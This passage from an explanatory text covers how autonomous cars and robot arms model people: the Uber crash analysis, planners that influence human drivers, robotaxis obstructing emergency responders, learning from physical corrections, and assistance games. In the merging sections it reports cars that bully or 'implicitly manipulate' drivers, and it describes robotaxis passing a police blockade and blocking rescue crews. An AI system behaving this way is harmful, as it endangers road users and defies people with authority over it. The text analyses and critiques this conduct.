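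The system first labeled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's movement from the typical goal of things with that label and the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already located it. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using that object's earlier positions.

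| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
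| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough and tracked her until the impact, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her velocity that she would cross, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers, although Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

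A constant-velocity model, the simplest hazard model in the hospital corridor example, needs only two positions to predict that someone walking across a road will keep crossing. Uber's system used a crude goal-directed model and did worse. Each time it relabelled the woman crossing the road, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

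A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough time to stop within its limits for normal driving. Those limits were a maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, and a maximum increase in braking of 5 metres per second squared each second. From 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), stopping within them takes about 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. By the time the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within the limits.

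Uber had also designed the system to delay braking for one second, because it worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres. By then, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

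The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, not the path prediction, because she kept looking at her phone throughout the trip. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. The board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. It listed as further factors that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

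Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking system to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated how the braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed and to include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software predicted Herzberg's path 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation tested the changes together, so it doesn't show whether keeping her past positions would have been enough without the added goal.

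Uber's cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death is too few to estimate a fatality rate, and the crash can't be used to judge how safe today's robotaxis are.

### Planning around a driver's reaction

Someone changing lanes in heavy traffic nudges towards the gap and counts on the driver behind to slow down. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles can't do this. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes such a car as physically safe but defensive, and hard for other drivers to interpret.

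Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that predicts how a driver will respond to each thing the car might do. Let x be the present positions and speeds of both cars, u_R the car's steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H the driver's. R_R and R_H are their reward functions. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

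u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The first line gives the driver's best response to a particular plan by the car. The second picks the plan that is best for the car, given that response. The car carries out the first step of that plan and then solves the problem again. This makes the car a leader and the driver a follower. The model assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do and doesn't try to influence it in return. Sadigh and colleagues chose this approach partly because solving the full game, in which each side reasons about the other, takes far too much computation, and partly because people don't solve such games in everyday driving.

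The planner gets R_H by inverse reinforcement learning. One person drove in a simulator, and the algorithm estimated how much weight that driver gave to speed, heading, staying in the lane, keeping away from the edge of the road and avoiding collisions.

To search for a good plan quickly, the planner also calculates how a small change in what the car does would change the driver's response:

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

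For example, suppose b measures how hard a driver brakes, c measures how sharply the self-driving car cuts in, and her reward is −b² − (c − b)². She dislikes both braking and braking too little for the situation. Her best response is b = c/2, so she brakes half a unit more for each extra unit of cutting in. The formula gives the same rate, −(−4)⁻¹ · 2 = ½, which the planner can use to decide how sharply to cut in.

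The two models of the driver lead to different behaviour in a simpler case, where a car can merge ahead of a driver or wait and merge behind her.

| Car's move | Driver's response | Value to the car | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | Brakes | 10 | −2 |
| Merge ahead | Keeps her speed | −100 | −50 |
| Merge behind | Keeps her speed | 4 | 0 |

If the car treats the other driver as an obstacle moving at constant speed, merging ahead is worth −100, so it merges behind. If it predicts her best response, it expects her to brake, since −2 is better for her than −50. Merging ahead is then worth 10, so the car cuts in. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast between their planner and one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

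In a test of the planner, ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The car's reward covered only its own driving in one version and also included a particular effect on the human driver in the other. A car rewarded for slowing the driver down merged in front of her. To make her move left or right, it straddled two lanes so that she went around it. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and people then went first much more often. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001 or lower), although people's movements didn't match the model exactly.

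This is good evidence that a car can influence drivers using a fairly rough model of them. The evidence is weaker for real roads, because each test involved a single human driver in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

### Bullies and distracted drivers

In the merging example, the driver's loss of 2 from braking doesn't affect the car's decision, and the car would still cut in if her loss were 49. The more she wants to avoid a crash, the larger the loss the car can impose on her.

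Later work on influencing drivers confirms this worry. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly *manipulate*" the human driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If she wants to go fast, it slows down to block her beside the widest gap in the other lane, which prompts her to move into it. The move may well suit her, but a driver on a real road would see only a car braking in front of her for no apparent reason.

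The other danger is that she doesn't respond as the model predicts, perhaps because she is looking at her phone or never lets anyone in. If the probability that she keeps her speed is p, merging ahead is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. This beats merging behind only if p is below about 5.5 per cent. A planner that assumes her best response sets p to zero, so it cuts in even if one driver in ten is distracted.

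One remedy is to test her first. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues have the car estimate the driver's style or attentiveness and reward it for reducing its uncertainty. It may edge towards her lane or inch into an intersection to see how she responds. Suppose the car starts with a 10 per cent estimate that she is distracted and would keep her speed. Attentive drivers ease off in response to a small nudge 80 per cent of the time, and distracted ones 10 per cent of the time. If she eases off, the probability that she is distracted falls to 1.4 per cent, and the car can merge ahead. If she doesn't, it rises to 33 per cent, and the car should wait. In their studies, probing identified drivers' hidden states significantly better than passive observation. The method still assumes that the nudge is safe, so the car would also need a worst-case fallback like the roundabout car's.

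Probing makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't make the car more considerate. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) notes that cars using game-theoretic planning were starting to become more aggressive, and adds a term to the car's objective for the inconvenience it causes the other driver. In the example, merging ahead would be worth 10 − 2λ, where λ is the weight the car gives to her loss. With λ above 3, the car merges behind her. If her loss from braking were 49, the car would wait for any λ above about 0.12. The courtesy term changes the answer to the last question in the opening section, because her goal now enters the car's reward. Someone still has to choose λ, and a very large value would make the car as timid as the one Sadigh and colleagues set out to replace.

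*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) instead proposes rewarding a self-driving car for behaving like the human drivers around it. Participants in its user study preferred the cohesive car, both as imagined passengers and as other drivers, even when its only advantages were social. Copying other drivers could also help when a car lacks a rule that they know, such as pulling over for an ambulance, but not when the road is empty or an instruction is meant only for that car.

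### When the person in the road is in charge

In a traffic break, police hold back traffic by driving slowly across the lanes in front of it. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, reports on a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo robotaxi tried to get around police cars doing this. Overtaking was wrong because the police were signalling everyone to stay back, though it would have been reasonable if the cars were just slow vehicles and the next lane was free. The video can't show how the robotaxi's software interpreted them.

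Predicting the officer's goal would not be enough to fix this, just as predicting the nurse's goal would not be enough to make the delivery robot wait for her. The car acts for its passenger, not for the officer, but the officer's instructions override the passenger's. The simplest way to represent this is to have the car seek the best route for its passenger using only the actions that the officer permits.

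A factory robot that stops in an uncertain situation rarely makes things worse, but a self-driving car that stops can block the only way through. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews and drive it away, as body camera footage shows (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

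The car also has to decide who counts as an officer. Suppose that ignoring a real officer's signal to stop has a cost of 50, and stopping for an impostor has a cost of 1. The car should then stop if there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the person is an officer. If someone waves it through a red light, the costs are the other way round, because obeying an impostor could cause a crash while refusing a real officer usually just holds up traffic. The car should then be more than 98 per cent sure. But if an ambulance is stuck behind it, refusing may cost 50 as well, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. One drawback of stopping so readily is that anyone with a reflective vest can bring the car to a halt. (AI agents that receive instructions from strangers raise a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

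Robotaxi companies already use people for some of these judgements. US senator Markey (2026) wrote in a letter to the federal vehicle-safety regulator that companies rely on remote assistants to guide cars through difficult or uncertain situations. His investigation found that standards and qualifications for this work vary widely between companies.

### What regulators now require

That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a public call to action in July 2026 after finding "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders over the previous several months. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving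 Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the letter to the industry, which calls this inability a "functional insufficiency". NHTSA thereby treats the failure as a defect in the car's ability to drive and doesn't excuse it as an unusual situation. It asked developers to present their solutions at meetings to be scheduled by the end of the month and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. The San Francisco video appeared four months later.

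California's new rules rely less on the car's ability to interpret its surroundings. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send an electronic order to clear an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies then have two minutes to get their cars out of the emergency zone (KTVU, *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*). They must also provide a manual override for first responders (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*).

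These measures resemble the off switch outside the agent's reasoning. An electronic order works whether or not the software can recognise a firefighter, and its sender's authority can be checked in advance, which is much harder with a gesture. But the order takes time, and two minutes is a long wait for an ambulance crew. Someone at the scene also has to request it while dealing with the emergency. An order to leave an area can't replace an officer who is letting cars through one at a time, so the car still needs to understand gestures.

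The rules also change who is held responsible for a driverless car's mistakes. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as closing a long-standing gap in enforcement. In San Francisco, a city supervisor wants to add fines for cars that interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there.

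None of this shows how often robotaxis get in the way. Calculating a rate would require both the number of incidents and the number of times driverless cars passed emergency scenes without trouble, and NHTSA's announcement gives neither. Crashes per million miles, the usual measure of road safety, would not be a substitute, because a car can delay a fire engine for several minutes without touching anything. A fleet could have fewer crashes than human drivers and still be a serious problem for ambulance crews. California's new reporting rules may eventually fill in part of the data, since companies must give the state details of incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases, but the reports will cover only the encounters that went wrong.

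## When a person pushes a robot: disturbance or correction

A self-driving car has to interpret gestures from a distance, but a robot arm that works beside someone also has to respond to her touch. If she pushes the arm down, she may have knocked it by accident or may be showing it how to do the task. Most controllers respond to both pushes the same way.

### An arm that yields and then goes back

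*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cabinet down to a table where someone is sitting. Suppose the arm plans to carry the cup 40 centimetres above the table, but the person would prefer 25, in case the cup slips.

The most common controller for arms that people touch is impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper. It sets the motor command, u_R, by the rule

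u_R = K · (planned position − actual position) + B · (planned velocity − actual velocity)

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the damping. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, she has to press with 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, to hold the cup 15 centimetres below its planned path. When she lets go, the spring term pulls the cup back up to 40 centimetres. She therefore has to keep pressing for the rest of the movement, and again the next time the robot brings her coffee.

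Yielding is a good safety response because it doesn't depend on why she pushed. Returning to the original plan is harder to justify. Some controllers resist the push instead, and others go limp so that she can guide the arm, but Losey and colleagues point out that these robots also resume their original plan afterwards. In effect, they treat the plan as correct and her force as a disturbance.

### The push as evidence about a hidden reward

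Losey and colleagues assume instead that she pushed because the robot was optimising the wrong thing. They write the reward she has in mind as

r = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

where x is the robot's state and u_H is her push. φ is a list of features, such as how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is, and θ is a list of weights for how much she cares about each one. The last term, with λ above zero, means that she would rather not have to push at all. She knows θ and the robot doesn't.

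This makes the problem a POMDP whose hidden state is θ, and each push is an observation of it. The observation is an unusual one, since it also moves the arm and lowers the reward. The probability of a push follows the noisily rational formula with β = 1:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

A robot that models a person's pushes as random disturbances would assign them a uniform distribution, so it would learn nothing from them about what the person wants.

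An exact solution would take far too long to compute while someone is leaning on the arm, so the robot uses three approximations. It plans as though it will know θ at the next step, which means that it never makes a move just to test her and never relies on her to push. It keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a full belief. It also compares whole paths, not single actions, and so it has to convert a brief push into a path:

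ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U_H

Here ξ_R is the planned path and U_H is the push, set to zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring points of the path while the two ends stay fixed, and μ sets the size of the bend. The result, ξ_H, is the robot's guess at the path she would have preferred. The robot then updates its estimate of θ:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

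Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α is the learning rate. If the bent path has a higher total for a feature than the planned path, that feature's weight increases.

For the coffee cup, suppose closeness to the table falls evenly from 1 at the tabletop to 0 half a metre above it, and a path's score is its average closeness. The planned path, at 40 centimetres, scores 0.2. Her push lowers the path to an average of 25 centimetres, which scores 0.5. If α is 1 and closeness started with a weight of 0, its new weight is 0 + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3.

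The robot now replans. Suppose that lowering the path by d metres raises closeness by 2d but adds a penalty of 2d² for the longer route. The robot maximises 0.3 × 2d − 2d², which gives d = 0.15, so the cup stays at 25 centimetres after she lets go. One push is enough with these numbers, but with a smaller α she would need several. Because the robot has learned a weight and not just a new path, it would also carry the cup low over a second table.

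In a simulation with only two possible values of θ, the robot's approximate method lost slightly more reward than a fuller solution, with a normalised regret of 0.62 against 0.55. Both did much better than impedance control.

### Ten people and a badly carried cup

Losey and colleagues then tested the method with ten people at the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-joint arm carried a cup in three tasks, each with a different fault: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone. Because people's preferences vary, the researchers showed participants the path to aim for and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little interaction as possible.

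With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's paths were closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated the two robots on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Responses were easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
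| Responses were unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

The differences in the two ratings of predictability were not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

The conditions favoured learning, because every push was a deliberate correction and the only weight the robot could adjust was always the right one. The study supports learning from people who mean to correct the robot, but it didn't test how the robot handles accidental contact.

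### One push, several possible lessons

Pushing a seven-joint arm in exactly one way is hard. Suppose the woman at the table lowers the cup as before but also accidentally tilts it slightly, and its uprightness score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The robot had given uprightness a weight of 0.5.

| Feature | Change caused by the push | Old weight | New weight, learning from everything | New weight, learning one feature |
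|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cup upright | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A robot that learns from every aspect of the push now puts less weight on not spilling her coffee. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to assume that she meant to change one thing at a time, and to update only the feature that changed most. In a simulation with a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards herself, this reduced the average time she spent correcting the robot from 5.24 to 3.56 time steps.

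A second study compared the two rules with 12 people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, on the same arm. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using. The table gives the results for learning one feature at a time, compared with learning from everything:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
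|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final height above table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants also thought the robot that learned one feature at a time updated its objective more accurately and left them less to undo, but they did not rate themselves as significantly more successful at teaching it.

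The result for height may be worse because a push meant to lower the cup can lower it a little but tilt it a lot. The rule then picks tilt, so the robot learns about tilt and ignores the correction to height. Limiting what the robot learns from a push helps only if the rule picks the feature the person had in mind.

### When the robot has no word for what she wants

A robot that learns from an accidental bump is as mistaken as one that ignores a deliberate correction. Suppose someone reaching for a pen bumps the arm and bends its path upwards by an average of 5 centimetres. The closeness score falls by 0.1, its weight drops from 0.3 to 0.2, and the robot carries the cup at 30 centimetres from then on. Impedance control would have handled the bump correctly, by yielding and then returning to the original path.

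A deliberate push can also mislead the robot if the person wants something that the robot's features don't represent. Suppose she turns the arm to straighten a tilted cup, but the robot represents only height. Her push will almost certainly change the height a little, so the robot learns a false preference about height and nothing about the tilt. Keeping a full belief over θ wouldn't help, because that belief covers only the weights of features the robot already has.

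Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check whether any of its features could explain the push. It finds the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual one:

β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

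where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. If lowering the cup takes 15 newtons straight down and she adds 3 newtons sideways, the difference between the squares is 9. If she adds 20 newtons sideways, it is 400, and β is 44 times smaller. So much wasted effort suggests that she wanted something other than a lower cup.

The robot converts β into a probability, p, that its features explain the push. For this it uses recorded pushes from people whose instructions the researchers knew. It then multiplies the update by p:

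θ_new = θ_old + α · p · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If p were 0.1, the push that raised the weight on closeness by 0.3 would raise it by only 0.03. A low β makes the robot learn less here, whereas it made Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter give people more room.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people on four cup-carrying tasks. Estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001) in the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference in the two where it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the estimate, but they didn't think the robot understood or completed the task any better. This is expected, because a robot that ignores an attempt to straighten the cup still carries it at an angle. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what she meant.

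The check can also miss a problem. In another test, 12 people guided the arm along a path that kept the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop as well, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. Adding features makes such coincidences more likely, since one of them will usually fit. More varied examples help, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a case where the noisily rational formula is a poor model of how this person pushes.

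### Separating a nudge from a knock

Estimating β does not reliably catch accidents, because a bump that lifts the arm straight up looks like a perfectly efficient request for a higher path. Engineers therefore also try to classify the contact. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes a sequence in which the robot detects a contact, decides whether it was intentional and, if so, may try to infer what the person wants. It also notes that a robot can mistake a hard part of the body for an object and fail to take precautions.

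The force and location of a contact provide some evidence of whether it was deliberate. The mobile robot in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) treats a touch as a command only if the force is above 5 newtons, and uses the part of the body that made contact to tell a deliberate touch from a collision. Other methods use changes in force over time. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021), recurrent neural networks classify the contact, and the arm then moves away from an accidental one or yields to an intentional one. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) describes a network that distinguishes collisions from clamping, where the robot has trapped part of someone's body.

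The robot's current activity can matter more than the force of a push or pull in judging whether it is deliberate. Frese, Zube and Frey (2020), in *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation*, suggest using the current stage of the task. During a handover, a pull is expected, and the robot lets go of the object when it senses one. Suppose a certain kind of pull is four times as likely when a person makes contact deliberately as when the contact is accidental. If 90 per cent of contacts during handovers are deliberate, there is a 97 per cent chance that such a pull is deliberate. If only 10 per cent of contacts are deliberate while the robot is driving past, the chance is 31 per cent.

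No classifier will always be right, so it makes sense to limit what depends on it. The arm in Losey and colleagues' studies follows its path by impedance control, so it yields to a push before the push has been interpreted. A classifier could then decide only whether to change θ. If it made a mistake, the person would have to push again or undo a wrong change to θ, but the arm would still have yielded.

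### Learning from when people step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tries to get more information from each correction, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm putting shapes into holes. A model given seven features of the arm's motion better predicted whether and when people would step in than one given only the usual noisily rational measure, which here compared path lengths. Removing that measure from the larger model still made its later predictions worse, so path length explains only part of people's behaviour.

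Adding timing to where a person first gripped the arm and which way she moved it also helped the robot infer where she wanted the shape to go. The benefit disappeared when the data included corrections in the last tenth of the movement. It also disappeared when the robot had data on where she let go, since people usually let go close to the goal. Timing can also mislead. In an earlier study, the same group found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

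Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treated each of 876 of these corrections as a set of comparisons. They assumed that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced, and that each moment leading up to the push was worse than the last. This assumes much less than treating the corrected path as ideal. The comparisons from after the push were good for inferring the goal, and those from before it predicted the time of the push to within about 0.9 seconds on average. A model combining both did well on each task, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data, but nobody has yet used it to control a robot.

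Another approach is to have the person correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path, so one push has several possible explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. Only the moved object can then explain the change. In a test with a cup next to the laptop, one of their models learned from scene edits that only the laptop mattered, but none learned this from corrections to the robot's path. The researchers made the edits themselves, and it is still unknown whether ordinary users would choose such informative ones.

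*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses people's corrections only to determine the directions in which the robot may adjust its movements. A separate task reward determines which adjustments it learns. A clumsy push therefore can't directly teach the robot a bad movement, but the robot also can't learn from a push that its task reward is wrong.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that robots can interpret many kinds of human behaviour in the same way. The robot needs to know what options the person had, and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. If c is the option she chose and ψ(c) is the corresponding behaviour, then

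P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ she had. This is the noisily rational formula again, applied to far more than movements:

| What people did | What they could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the arm | Pushed it differently | The paths that each push would produce |
| Switched the robot off | Left it running | Stopping here and carrying on |
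| Told it to avoid the rug | Given another instruction | The paths that fit each instruction |
| Left a carpet spotless | Walked across it | The past behaviour that would leave the carpet in each state |

As in the off-switch game, a person switching the robot off is evidence that its plan was harmful. The robot can also use that evidence later to avoid similar plans. The carpet is evidence even though the robot never saw anyone walk around it.

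Jeon and colleagues add that the robot can learn from which kind of feedback she chooses. If she switches it off when she could have nudged it, she probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

All of these inferences depend on the robot knowing what her options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it can be wrong about those options. She may have been across the room with only the remote control in her hand, in which case the robot can't infer from being switched off whether a nudge would have worked. The carpet may be spotless because someone laid it yesterday. A person who trips and grabs the robot's arm has not chosen between paths, so no list of options will lead the robot to the right inference.

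The formula also assumes that the person making the choice is the one whose reward the robot should learn. A cleaner who pushes the arm aside to wipe the table shows what she wants, but the robot should be learning the reward of the person the coffee is for.

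## Assistance games: acting for a person whose goal is hidden

An assistance game is a general model of a machine acting for a person whose goal it cannot observe, such as a robot arm that infers from a push how someone wants her coffee carried. The human and the machine act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The off-switch game is a very small example.

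### Two definitions, one symbol apart

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a version called the hidden-goal MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP with a list of possible goals, a separate set of actions for the assistant, and the user's policy, π, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal. The user picks a goal at the start of an episode, and she and the assistant take turns acting until they reach it. The assistant sees the world and everything she does, but not the goal. Its performance is measured by the user's rewards.

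Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and Θ is the set of possible values of θ. R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive at each step, and P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. A solution is a policy for each player that together give the highest expected total reward.

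The robot maximises the human's reward without taking on her tastes. If she wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for her to have coffee, not to drink some itself. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the naive plan this work was meant to improve on, in which developers would infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it.

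Fern and colleagues include the user's policy, π, in their definition. They take her behaviour as given and assume that she is oblivious to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave her policy out of their definition, so she can choose it with the robot in mind.

### Folding a person into the environment

If the human's policy is fixed, a designer can combine it with the transition probabilities:

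P(s′, a_H | s, a_R, θ) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

The robot is now the only decision-maker, and θ is the hidden part of the state, as in the opening section. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving such a POMDP, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues explain in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

This complicates the contrast between hazards and agents, because the person now occupies the same place in the equations as a hazard would. Fern and colleagues prove that any POMDP can be rewritten as a hidden-goal MDP in which the world is completely predictable and all the randomness comes from the user's policy. In their proof, the user picks a goal in secret and then acts at random, so the assistant learns nothing useful until it is too late. They call such cases pathological, but the definition allows a user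 who is only a source of randomness.

How the robot treats a person therefore depends on θ appearing in both the probability of her actions and the robot's reward, not on her place in the equations.

Suppose a nurse is about to treat a patient, and the robot can fetch either a dressing kit or an infusion kit. At first she is equally likely to want either. Then she puts on sterile gloves, which she does with probability 0.8 before changing a dressing and 0.3 before setting up an infusion. The probability that she wants the dressing kit rises to

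0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The right kit is worth +10 to her and the wrong one −10, so fetching the dressing kit at once has an expected value of 7.27 − 2.73, or about 4.5. The robot could also ask her first, which subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. If she answers correctly, the robot always brings the right kit, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. With these values, the robot should ask unless it is more than 95 per cent sure which kit she needs.

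| What the robot assumes | Belief in dressing kit | Fetch at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actions and answers depend on her goal | 0.727 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Only her answers depend on it | 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Neither depends on it | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The robot in the last row has the right objective, but it models her as noise, so it never asks and has no reason to prefer one kit to the other. The opposite fault would arise if the hospital gave the robot 10 points for any delivery. Its belief would still rise to 0.727, but it would have no use for the knowledge and wouldn't give up any points to ask.

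### What an oblivious user gains

Treating the user as a fixed part of the world works well on simple tasks, though it is crude. Fern and colleagues tested two versions of their assistant with 12 computer science students in a grid of rooms, where the assistant tried to open the door each student needed next. The assistant started with the noisily rational formula as its model of the students and adjusted the model after every episode. With the two versions, students needed 55 and 51 per cent fewer actions than an ideal user would need alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In a kitchen game with eight recipes, the two versions saved 64 and 54 per cent.

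The assistants did not plan far ahead. Fern and colleagues show why this can be enough if help never hurts and the user always accepts useful help. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, one that picks the most probable next action then misses, on average, no more chances to help than the entropy of the goals in bits, a measure of how uncertain they are. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is 3 bits, so the assistant misses at most three chances on average. Each wrong guess rules out enough goals to make the next guess better.

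### When she knows that the robot is learning

A person who knows that the robot is watching may act differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ, between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

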